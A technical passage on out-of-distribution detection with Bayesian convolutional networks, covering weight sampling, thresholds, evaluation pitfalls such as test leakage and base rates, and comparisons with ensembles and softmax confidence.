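Nguyen and colleagues combined these cosine distances with predictive entropy, mutual information and maximum softmax probability as inputs to a small second classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest. They trained this classifier on labelled examples of digits and one OOD dataset, then tested it on two other OOD datasets. With 1,000 training examples of each kind, adding the distances raised the random forest's AUROC from around 96% to between 97.8% and 98.8%. With ten of each, the AUROC rose from around 94%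 to between 95.4% and 97.8%.

These figures are averages over 100 random choices of examples, so the improvement is reliable for this network. But they are not comparable with Raina's, because his detector uses no labelled OOD images. The method can help a user who has a few real OOD images. Without any, the user would have to choose one layer and use its cosine distance alone, or invent a rule for combining layers.

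Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use all the layers, but measure the connections between them. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they multiply every weight by the activation it receives and take the absolute value as the strength of that connection. They keep the strongest connections that link all the units without forming a loop, which gives a list of strengths for each weight sample. The score is the variance of these lists across weight samples, averaged over the layers. Their test compares the distribution of scores for a group of inputs with that for familiar inputs, so it is better suited to detecting a change in a data source than to flagging single images.

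### How many weight samples to draw

The number of weight samples varies widely between studies. Nguyen and colleagues used 32, Borras and colleagues 100, and Raina 500. A score from a finite number of samples has both systematic and random error.

The systematic error is that mutual information comes out too low on average. When the spread between predictions is small, the average estimate from $M$ samples is approximately

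$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big) \times \text{true mutual information}$$

That is half the true value with two samples, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The factor is about the same for every image, so it barely affects the ranking. It does affect the threshold, so a threshold set with 100 samples should not be used with ten.

The random error can be more serious. Suppose half of the posterior gives an image probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes, and the other half gives 0.01 and 0.99. With two weight samples, there is a 50% chance that both come from the same half, which makes the estimated mutual information 0 instead of 0.64. With ten samples, that chance falls to 0.2%, and the estimate is typically 0.59, give or take 0.07.

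More samples are needed when disagreement is rare. If only 5% of the posterior disagrees with the rest, the true mutual information is 0.17, well above that of a clear image. But ten samples have a 60% chance of including none of the networks that disagree, which makes the score 0. With 100 samples, this chance falls to 0.6%.

In a simple model, the exact scores of in-distribution and OOD images are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%. If scoring with ten weight samples adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC falls to 89.7%. With 100 samples, the error's standard deviation falls to about 0.16 and the AUROC is 91.9%, so using 500 would barely improve it.

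The size of the error depends on the network and the score, so the user has to measure it. One way, which requires no OOD images, is to score the same validation images twice with two independent sets of weight samples and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ noticeably, the user can double $M$ and repeat the comparison.

### Time, memory and energy

Each weight sample requires its own forward pass, so 500 samples take 500 times as much computation as one pass through an ordinary network. The running time can increase by much less, because a graphics processor can run many passes in parallel. Raina and Schmah report inference times of 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for their Bayesian methods with 500 samples, and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for ordinary networks. If only the last layer is Bayesian, the earlier layers need to run only once, and repeating the last layer takes very little computation.

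Memory use depends on whether the user stores the weight samples. A LeNet-5 takes about 0.25 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 500 copies take 123 megabytes. A ResNet34 has about 21 million weights, so 500 copies would take around 42 gigabytes. The user can instead store only the means and spreads, which take about 170 megabytes for the ResNet34, and draw the samples when needed. Fixing the random seeds makes the draws repeatable, so an image gets the same score every time.

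Energy use matters most on small devices. *Optimizing Convolutional Operation and Dataflow in FPGA Acceleration of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) describes a design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. Like the two-convolution layer, the chip samples activations instead of weights, and it computes their means and variances in parallel. The chip used 116 millijoules per image to run a Bayesian VGG16, a larger convolutional network, compared with 5,363 for a desktop processor and 7,548 for a graphics card.

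These energy figures probably cover a single forward pass. At the reported efficiency, they correspond to about 1.3 billion operations per image, roughly what one VGG16 pass needs when the chip computes both means and variances. The reported latency is also only 17% above that of an ordinary VGG16, which would be hard to achieve with several passes. The paper's detection test used ten samples, so a complete score might take about ten times the energy, or 1.2 joules.

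The chip's lower numerical precision reduced detection performance only slightly. With the highest averaged class probability as the score, the network trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers as OOD with an AUROC of 89.2% on the chip and 90.1% on a desktop computer. Mean predictive entropy was 0.14 for normal CIFAR-10 images, 1.36 for noisy versions of them and 2.21 for house numbers. The AUROC shows that the scores for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers still overlap, although the mean entropy for house numbers is close to the maximum of 2.30.

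The chip samples activations, so its noise is drawn separately at each position, which may hide some disagreement. The desktop figure can't show whether it does if the software version samples activations in the same way. A comparison with a version that draws whole filters once per weight sample would.

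## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A score only ranks images from less to more suspicious. To decide which ones to flag, the user also needs a threshold. The usual way of setting one requires no OOD images:

1. Hold out in-distribution images that play no part in training.
2. Score them with the same number of weight samples that the detector will use later.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, and place the threshold at the $100(1-\alpha)$ percentile of these scores.
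4. Freeze every setting, score OOD datasets that influenced none of the choices, and count how many of their images fall below the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out images and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold lies between the 50th and 51st highest scores. The false-alarm rate on new images will differ a little from 5%, because the threshold depends on which images were held out. The standard deviation of this difference is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$ for $n$ held-out images. It is 2.2 percentage points with 100 images, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 12,000, the size of the MNIST validation set in the LeNet-5 recipe.

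Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the network has already fitted them. They tend to score lower than new images, so the resulting threshold causes too many false alarms. The recipe's validation images have a milder form of the same problem, since the training program keeps whichever parameters classify them best. Using a third set of images only for the threshold avoids this problem.

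### Tuning the threshold on expected threats

A user who expects a particular kind of unfamiliar image might prefer to tune the threshold on examples of it. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared this with other ways of setting the threshold for 24 detectors on ordinary networks. They tested nine kinds of threat, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. The detectors had to flag wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs as such.

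Dang and colleagues got the best results when they tuned the threshold on familiar images and examples of the threat used in the final test. When that threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone worked at least as well as mixing in examples of the eight other threats. With familiar images alone, they set the threshold to separate the network's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

The threshold also depends on which score it is chosen to maximise. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold flagged every image. This can happen when most predictions in the tuning data are wrong. If 80% are wrong, flagging everything gives an F1 score of 0.89, while catching three quarters of the errors with no false alarms gives only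 0.86. The geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions left unflagged avoids this problem, because it is zero for a detector that flags everything.

Thresholds tuned with the geometric mean also balanced misses and false alarms better than thresholds set at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate. A user who knows how harmful each kind of error would be can choose a different rate if needed.

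### How test images leak into the detector

Leakage means that information from the test data influences the detector or its settings. It can happen in many ways with a Bayesian CNN, because the user chooses a prior, starting spreads, a factor on the divergence and a score. Suppose ten variants are equally good, but their measured AUROCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Someone who tries all ten on the test OOD images and reports the best will overstate the AUROC by about 3 points on average. The factor of 100 that Raina applied to the last layer and the mixture prior that Raina and Schmah tuned are choices of this kind, and they are harmless only if they were made without using the test OOD images.

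Choosing when to stop training can also leak test labels. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measured this effect for twelve anomaly detectors on graphs, which are data made of nodes and links. Using test labels to pick the saved network raised results by an average of 8.1 points (interval 5.4 to 11.0) compared with using normal validation data. It also changed which three detectors ranked highest. The effect may differ in size for images.

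Separate tuning data prevent this leak, but the result then depends on which data the user picks. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned VRA, a detector with three adjustable parameters, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC for house numbers was 74.7% after tuning on random noise and 88.9% after tuning on adversarially altered photographs. It reached 91.5% with their own method, which uses only the training set:

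1. Remove a few classes at random and train a network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as OOD.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the detector settings that work best on average.
4. Apply these settings to the network trained on all classes.

The CIFAR-10 experiments required 50 extra networks, because between one and five classes were removed, with ten random choices of classes for each number. Training these networks would take about 19 hours at the 0.38 hours that Shen and colleagues needed for a variational ResNet-20.

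*OpenOOD v1.5* supplies OOD validation images, but for CIFAR networks they come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test sets. This shared source might favour detectors with many parameters. Mondal and colleagues tested a detector with seven parameters, and on CIFAR-10 its average near-OOD AUROC was 89.7% when tuned on these images and 86.8% when tuned on held-out classes. But on CIFAR-100 the two results were almost equal, so the shared source may not explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

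Some mistakes make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which memos were meant to be the OOD class but were also in the training data. The detector correctly scored them as in-distribution, so its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. The AUROC rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained. An AUROC well below 50% is therefore a reason to check the data before blaming the method.

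OOD test sets can also contain objects from the training classes. Balachandran reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half of the images in some popular OOD test sets for ImageNet show objects from ImageNet classes. Even a smaller share distorts the results. If 20% of the OOD images are really in-distribution, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% will have a measured AUROC of $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 = 86\%$. A true miss rate of 10% will be measured as $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 95 = 27\%$.

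### Most alarms are false when OOD images are rare

Suppose a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. It will flag 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution images. If it misses half of the OOD images, it catches 50, so only 50 of its 545 alarms, or 9%, are correct. If it misses 6%, it catches 94, and 16% of its alarms are correct.

Both miss rates are realistic. With predictive entropy, Raina's networks missed 6.0% of clothing images when trained on digits, and 50.7% of CIFAR-100 images when trained on CIFAR-10. But he tested on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, as Raina and Schmah did, and in such a mixture nearly all alarms are correct:

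| Share of OOD images | Correct alarms, 6% missed | Correct alarms, half missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 of 589 (16%) | 50 of 545 (9%) |
| 50% | 4,700 of 4,950 (95%) | 2,500 of 2,750 (91%) |

The AUROC is the same in both rows because it is calculated from pairs of one OOD image and one in-distribution image, so it doesn't depend on how rare either kind is. It was 98.8% for the clothing and 90.3% for CIFAR-100, and you couldn't tell from either figure that five out of six alarms could be false.

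A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more OOD images. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 98.8% misses about 6% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, close to what Raina measured for clothing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same detector would catch 80 of the 100 OOD images and raise 99 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would catch 54 and raise 10 false alarms, so 84% of its alarms would be correct. Setting such a strict threshold also requires more held-out data, because only one in 1,000 held-out images would score above it.

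### Two ways of reporting results at 95%

Papers often report one error rate with the other fixed, and there are two conventions:

- **Misses when 95% of in-distribution inputs pass.** The threshold comes from in-distribution images, as in the procedure above.
- **False alarms when 95% of OOD inputs are caught.** The threshold comes from the OOD test images.

The two figures are equal if both groups of scores follow normal curves of the same width, but they can differ greatly if one group is more spread out. The next table has two such cases, with normally distributed scores:

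| In-distribution scores | OOD scores | AUROC | Misses, 95% of in-distribution pass | False alarms, 95% of OOD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Mean 3, standard deviation 2 | 91% | 25% | 61% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 91% | 61% | 25% |

Researchers disagree about whether in-distribution (ID) or OOD is the positive class, so FPR95 can mean different things. Raina and Schmah treat OOD as positive, which makes it a false-alarm rate, but for some others it is a miss rate. Raina also treats OOD as positive but reports misses, so he calls his figure FNR95, for "false-negative rate". The benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by specifying that its threshold is "ID-anchored".

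For mutual information, Raina and Schmah's 21% for clothing came from a network trained on a few thousand digits, and Raina's 29% came from one trained on 48,000. The first figure measures false alarms and the second measures misses, so they don't show that the smaller training set gave the better detector.

For a detector in use, the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, because setting a threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs requires a representative sample of them.

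### A test with generated images

It is hard to say where the training distribution ends when the images are photographs. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) by generating the training images with a program, so they knew which features it could never produce.

The images are 40 × 40 pixels in greyscale. Half contain only noise, and the other half also contain a bright spot that grows larger and brighter as its amplitude increases. Ancell and colleagues trained a Bayesian CNN to estimate this amplitude, which they set to zero for images without a spot. They used Flipout on 10,000 images for 600 epochs, with an independent Gaussian for each weight and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1.

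The network outputs a number rather than a class, so the score is the standard deviation of the estimated amplitude across 100 weight samples. As described above, the detector flags an image if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores of in-distribution validation images.

The researchers created OOD images either by turning random pixels black or white (salt-and-pepper noise) or by blending a generated image with a photograph from ImageNet in steps of 10%, ending with the photograph alone. For comparison, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces imitations of the training images and a second, the discriminator, learns to recognise them. The discriminator can then serve as an OOD detector.

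On salt-and-pepper noise, the Bayesian network and the discriminator flagged similar shares of images, except when the noise affected between 5% and 30% of the pixels. On blends with photographs, the Bayesian network did worse. The share it flagged levelled off at 60% to 70%, so it missed about a third of images that look nothing like a spot on a noisy background. The paper is inconsistent about these results. In one sentence, 60% to 70% is the share *not* flagged, and the two methods have "similar sensitivity" in the introduction but the Bayesian network is slightly worse in the conclusion. The Bayesian network has a practical advantage because it also estimates the amplitude, which the discriminator cannot do.

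Ancell and colleagues then varied the training, averaging each result over five networks. Detection improved with more training images, from 100 to 60,000, and with more epochs. The amplitude estimates became more accurate at the same time. Longer training may help because the spreads of the weights take time to settle, although better-trained filters could also explain the improvement. Adding filters helped up to a point, and the best results came with 8 to 32 filters in the first layer and 16 to 64 in the second.

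Among in-distribution images, the network gave the highest uncertainty scores to spots of medium amplitude, because their appearance varies most with their position. A 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all in-distribution images, and medium spots probably caused most of the false alarms here. A user can check for this by computing the rate separately for each class or type of image.

Knowing the generator is not enough to calculate the probability density of a 40 × 40 image. In a smaller experiment with 2 × 2 pixels, Ancell and colleagues calculated the density exactly and found that average uncertainty fell as density rose. However, density was highest for mid-grey images and fell steadily towards black and white, so rare images were also the farthest from the centre of the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether uncertainty followed density or distance. A generator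 that produced dark and light images but nothing between them would separate the two effects.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

Retraining the same network from a different random start gives a somewhat different detector. Suppose five runs, each with its own threshold, have miss rates of 18%, 20%, 22%, 23% and 27%. The mean is 22% and the standard deviation is 3.4 points. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is $22 \pm 2.78 \times 3.4/\sqrt{5}$, or about 18% to 26%. If a single run missed 22% of 5,000 OOD images, its interval would be much narrower, 22% ± 1.1 points, because it would account only for the choice of test images.

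A published "±" figure doesn't always show how much a result would change if the network were trained again. Raina and Schmah's average AUROC for mutual information on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 10.2 points, which measures only the variation between four OOD datasets.

Small test sets give imprecise estimates of the miss rate. If a detector misses none of 100 OOD images, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

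### Monitoring and flagged images

Once the detector is in use, the user doesn't know which images are OOD but can still track how many are flagged. With 10,000 familiar images a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector should flag 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. In the rare-image example, the better detector's 589 alarms would stand out clearly on a single day, even though most of them are false. The weaker detector's 545 alarms would be only two standard deviations above normal.

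This calculation assumes that the images are independent, which successive video frames are not. It also assumes that the true false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. If the threshold came from 1,000 images, the rate could easily be 5.7%, which gives 570 alarms a day with no OOD images. It is safer to estimate the normal number of alarms from an initial period in which people check the images.

Counting alarms does not show how many OOD images the detector missed, so someone also has to inspect a random sample of the images that passed. If the weaker detector passes 9,455 images and 50 of them are OOD, an inspector who checks 1,000 would find about five.

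The right response to a flagged image depends on the application. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) recommends discarding the prediction if the network's internal features lack the content it needs for the task. An aircraft then needs another source of guidance, whereas a hospital can send the scan to a doctor. In the rare-image example, people would review about eleven flagged images for each OOD image the weaker detector catches, and about six for each one the better detector catches. A detector is worth using if missing an OOD image would be worse than having to do that many reviews.

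Reviewed images can be used to train the next network, but they are then no longer suitable for testing it. The new network also needs a new threshold.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

Many users want a detector mainly to prevent errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that OOD detection is a poor substitute for detecting errors, because networks make mistakes on familiar images and are often right about unfamiliar ones. They tested this on 27 OOD datasets, with two ordinary networks for each. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted the wrong predictions it would catch.

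When the OOD images came from new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and it was lower still for altered photographs and adversarial attacks. The perfect detector also rejected many correct predictions. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network still classified about 80% of photographs correctly after their brightness was doubled.

The 93% figure depends heavily on the proportion of OOD images in the test. If a network with 93% accuracy on familiar images is tested on 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes, it makes 700 errors on the familiar images and misclassifies all the others. A perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of these 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only 100 of 10,000 test images are OOD, it would catch 100 of 793 errors, or 13%. OOD images would be rare where most detectors are used, so the criticism is much stronger there than the published median suggests.

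Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, none of them Bayesian, and found that the best at detecting OOD inputs were not always the best at detecting errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies their distinction to aircraft landing systems. OOD detection is still the right test for someone who wants to discover new classes or notice that a camera has changed.

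The choice of score for a Bayesian CNN depends on whether the aim is to detect OOD inputs or to catch errors. Flagging an ambiguous digit is a false alarm in OOD detection, but it helps to prevent errors, because the network will often be wrong about such digits. Predictive entropy is therefore the more natural score for catching errors.

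## Comparison with softmax confidence and ensembles

A Bayesian CNN takes more work to train and run than an ordinary network, so it is only worth using as a detector if it catches more OOD images than simpler methods. The usual alternatives are the confidence of one ordinary network, the averaged predictions of several, and the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. A comparison is fair only if the networks have similar accuracy and computing requirements, and most of the comparisons below don't meet both conditions.

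### What each detector needs

*What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?* points out that Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, needs no calculation beyond the ordinary forward pass. The same is true of softmax entropy, which some researchers use instead.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the deep ensemble in 2017. It consists of several ordinary networks of the same design, each trained on the whole training set from a different random initialization. The user averages their class probabilities and computes predictive entropy or mutual information as for weight samples. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of ensembles of up to 50 networks, in which five networks gave most of the improvement.

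*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) treats ensembles as a rough approximation to the posterior, although they were first proposed as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Each ensemble member is a single point at a different solution, whereas a mean-field Gaussian covers the region around a single solution. The two can be combined by training several Bayesian networks from different initializations.

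Other detectors use the features of a single network, which are the inputs to its last layer. Deep deterministic uncertainty, by Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training. It flags an image if the image's features have a low density under all of these Gaussians. The spectrally normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

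A density score can flag unusual images that softmax confidence accepts. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 for cats and 2 for dogs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "dog" at feature value $x$ is $1/(1 + e^{-4x})$. This is 99.97% for a typical dog, with $x = 2$, and even closer to 100% for an image with $x = 10$, although the density there is about $10^{14}$ times lower than at the centre of the dog class.

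Feature density doesn't help if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. Both methods therefore use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much the layer can stretch distances before that addition. If the limit is a factor $c$ below 1, each layer preserves at least $1 - c$ of the distance between two images. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers could shrink a distance to 0.1% of the original.

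The costs, for $K$ ensemble members or $M$ weight samples, are:

| Detector | Training runs | Forward passes per image | Stored values per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature density | 1, plus one pass over the training images | 1 | 1, plus the Gaussians |
| SNGP | 1 | 1 | 1, plus the Gaussian process |
| Deep ensemble | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $M$ | 1 |
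| Mean-field Bayesian CNN | 1 | $M$ | 2 |

Ovadia and colleagues use much the same method to count the resources needed for softmax confidence, ensembles, dropout and variational networks, but training times differ. An epoch of mean-field training took almost three times as long as an epoch with dropout in Farquhar and colleagues' retina networks. Training with IVON took no longer than ordinary training.

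### Few training images

A Bayesian network should be most likely to improve OOD detection when training data are scarce, because the prior then has the most influence. Raina and Schmah tested this by training a Bayesian LeNet-5 and an ordinary one on the same 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They used images of clothing, other alphabets, Japanese characters and printed letters as OOD data. The AUROCs below are averages over these four datasets, and kNN+ is the class-conditional nearest-neighbour score described earlier.

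| Training digits | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Bayesian | AUROC: softmax entropy, ordinary | AUROC: predictive entropy, Bayesian | AUROC: kNN+, ordinary | AUROC: kNN+, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 46.8% | 85.8% | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.3% | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 79.4% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

With 1,000 digits, the Bayesian network's predictive entropy beats the ordinary network's softmax entropy by 18.5 points. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, the Bayesian network wrongly flags 30% of digits, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

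With 1,000 training digits, however, the ordinary network misclassifies about 12% of test digits and the Bayesian one about 5%, which alone would cause some extra false alarms. This is probably not the main reason for the AUROC gap, because with 5,000 training digits the accuracies are within a percentage point of each other and the AUROCs still differ by 16 points.

It is less clear that the posterior is responsible. With 1,000 digits, training lasts only 800 updates, so the standard deviations of the weights can grow from 0.0067 to at most about 0.015. As in the CIFAR-10 training discussed earlier, the disagreement between weight samples may therefore depend more on the starting value of these standard deviations than on the data.

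The Bayesian network's divergence term also acts like weight decay. Raina and Schmah list no weight decay or dropout for the ordinary network, so part of its disadvantage may come from a lack of regularisation. Scoring the images in a single forward pass with only the Bayesian network's mean weights would help separate these explanations. So would adding weight decay to the ordinary network and tuning it on the validation digits.

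The ordinary network's AUROC of 46.8% with 500 digits, slightly worse than chance, comes mostly from the dataset of characters from other alphabets. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of only 14.5% there, so the network was usually more confident about these characters than about digits. Raina and Schmah don't explain this. The original images in that dataset show dark strokes on a light background, the reverse of MNIST, and if nobody inverted them, the large bright areas could have produced very large logits. The result would then be weak evidence about how the network responds to unfamiliar shapes.

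The choice of score matters at least as much as the choice of network. For the same characters and the same ordinary network, the distance to the nearest training images in logit space had an AUROC of 99.1%. Averaged over all four datasets, this nearest-neighbour score reached 86.0% with 500 digits, about the same as the Bayesian network's predictive entropy. The nearest-neighbour score takes one forward pass instead of 500, plus a search through the stored logits of the training images.

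Even in this experiment, the Bayesian network's advantage depends on the score. When both networks use kNN+, the Bayesian network is ahead by 5.5 points with 500 digits, 6.8 with 1,000 and 2.4 with 5,000. With the plain nearest-neighbour score, the networks differ by at most 1.4 points, and the ordinary network is ahead with 500 digits.

Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment used 5,000 images and started both kinds of ResNet18 from ImageNet weights. The Bayesian network was 88.0% accurate and the ordinary one 86.1%. These are the average AUROCs over house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures:

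| Score | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Maximum logit | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| kNN+ | 90.3% | 90.9% |

The advantage in entropy has shrunk to 0.7 points, perhaps because pretraining gives the ordinary network much of the information that the Bayesian network receives through its prior. The remaining gap is also smaller than the variation between training runs. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Shen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.0 point in the AUROC for house numbers. Predictive entropy was ahead on all four OOD datasets, but the same two networks produced all the scores, so the four results aren't independent.

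Neither experiment includes a deep ensemble. Five LeNet-5 networks would have been easy to train on a few thousand digits and would have needed five passes per image instead of 500. The results therefore show only that a Bayesian network can beat a single ordinary network.

*Performance evaluation of Bayesian neural networks in detecting out-of-distribution image data* (Minagawa, Ando and Asai, 2024) reports high detection performance for Bayesian networks trained on each of five benchmark datasets. It also reports that preprocessing the images improved detection on some of the data. High performance alone doesn't establish an advantage over ordinary networks, which also do well on many of the standard pairs of datasets.

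### Early comparisons on larger datasets

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons. It covered softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference for the whole network or only its last layer. It also covered temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out images so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

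On MNIST, a variational LeNet-5-style network trained with Flipout was the least accurate on normal digits but had the highest entropy on printed letters. Most of the other methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence. However, the variational network was also the least confident in general. Ovadia and colleagues plotted the scores but did not calculate an AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much the higher entropy would help a detector.

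Among the CIFAR-10 networks, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on house numbers, but dividing all logits by the same constant also raises the entropy of familiar images. With two classes, it doesn't change how the images rank by entropy, so the AUROC stays the same.

Most of the comparison used distorted photographs of familiar classes, with 16 kinds of distortion at five levels. The table gives the median Brier score, the squared error of the predicted class probabilities, so lower is better.

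| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.431 | 0.766 |
| Variational inference, more layers | 0.363 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.667 |

Ensembles were best on both datasets. Size alone did not explain this, because an ordinary network with twice as many filters was no better on strongly distorted images. The variational CIFAR-10 network beat a single ordinary one, but to make it work, Ovadia and colleagues had to make only one layer in each residual branch variational, remove batch normalisation, and tune the starting values carefully. On ImageNet they used variational inference only in the last layer, and this network did worse than the ordinary one.

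Last-layer methods did no better on unfamiliar classes. On house numbers, both last-layer variational inference and last-layer dropout performed worse than the ordinary network. Replacing the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network with a variational Gaussian process did not improve on either method. This design resembles SNGP but lacks the spectral normalisation that keeps different images apart in feature space.

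Ovadia and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on DNA sequences, with 10 known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct less than 65% of the time.

The methods were not compared at equal compute. The ensemble had the advantage of more training, with ten runs to the variational network's one, but it averaged predictions from only ten forward passes, whereas the variational network used 128 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on MNIST.

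Subedar, Krishnan and colleagues had more success with variational final layers in *Uncertainty aware audiovisual activity recognition using deep Bayesian variational inference*. They trained networks to recognise 54 kinds of activity in short video clips with sound and used 54 other activities as OOD data. The Bayesian network had three variational layers in place of the ordinary network's last three layers, and each clip passed through the variational layers 40 times. The ordinary network was often highly confident about the unknown activities, while the Bayesian network's mutual information was higher for them than for the known ones.

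This evidence is weaker than it looks. It consists of histograms that show confidence for the ordinary network but mutual information for the Bayesian network, so both the network and the score differ. The 10.2% improvement that Subedar and colleagues emphasise is in classifying the known activities, not in detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Seligmann and colleagues compared newer methods on photographs with more realistic changes, such as wildlife pictures from new camera locations, satellite images from later years and cell images from new laboratory batches. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In all three image-classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than any single Bayesian network, even though all members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and differed only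 in their last layers.

Single variational networks gave mixed results. Bayes by Backprop was better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout on the wildlife and satellite images. On the cell images, which had 1,139 classes, it was far less accurate than the methods that don't use variational inference. IVON was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop on wildlife but barely better than an ordinary network on satellite images.

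A well-calibrated classifier can still be a poor OOD detector. Ovadia and colleagues mention that a classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, it would assign 10% to each class for every image, so its AUROC as a detector would be 50%. The advantage of ensembles in these tests therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that they also detect OOD images better.

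In one comparison, Seligmann and colleagues measured how closely each method reproduced the predictions of a much more computationally demanding simulation of the posterior on CIFAR-10. Single Bayesian networks trained with IVON or dropout came closer than a deep ensemble, and an ensemble of IVON networks came closest. A deep ensemble can therefore predict better than a single Bayesian network while approximating the posterior less well, although critics have questioned whether the simulation itself represents the posterior well.

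### IVON on full CIFAR-10

Shen and colleagues ran a cleaner test of detection. They trained a ResNet-20 on the full CIFAR-10 training set with each method and used images of house numbers and flowers as OOD data. For IVON, they averaged the predictions of 64 weight samples.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 91.9% | 86.7% ± 1.0 | 86.3% ± 0.3 |
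| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 87.0% ± 0.3 | 88.2% ± 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 88.0% ± 0.8 | 87.8% ± 0.9 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 88.9% ± 1.1 | 89.3% ± 0.6 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 89.3% ± 0.6 | 89.0% ± 0.4 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 89.2% ± 0.4 | 89.0% ± 0.5 |

IVON beats the ordinary network by 2.5 points on house numbers and 2.7 on flowers. Their accuracies are within a percentage point of each other and their training times are the same, so this is the best evidence here that variational training improves detection over a single ordinary network. The remaining difference in computation is that IVON uses 64 forward passes instead of one. Bayes by Backprop has a clear advantage only on flowers, which suggests that the choice of optimiser matters as much as the decision to use a Bayesian network.

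SWAG saves the weights at intervals during ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to them. It detected both kinds of OOD image about as well as IVON, so the improvement isn't specific to variational inference. A user with an existing training program may therefore get the same benefit without maximising the ELBO.

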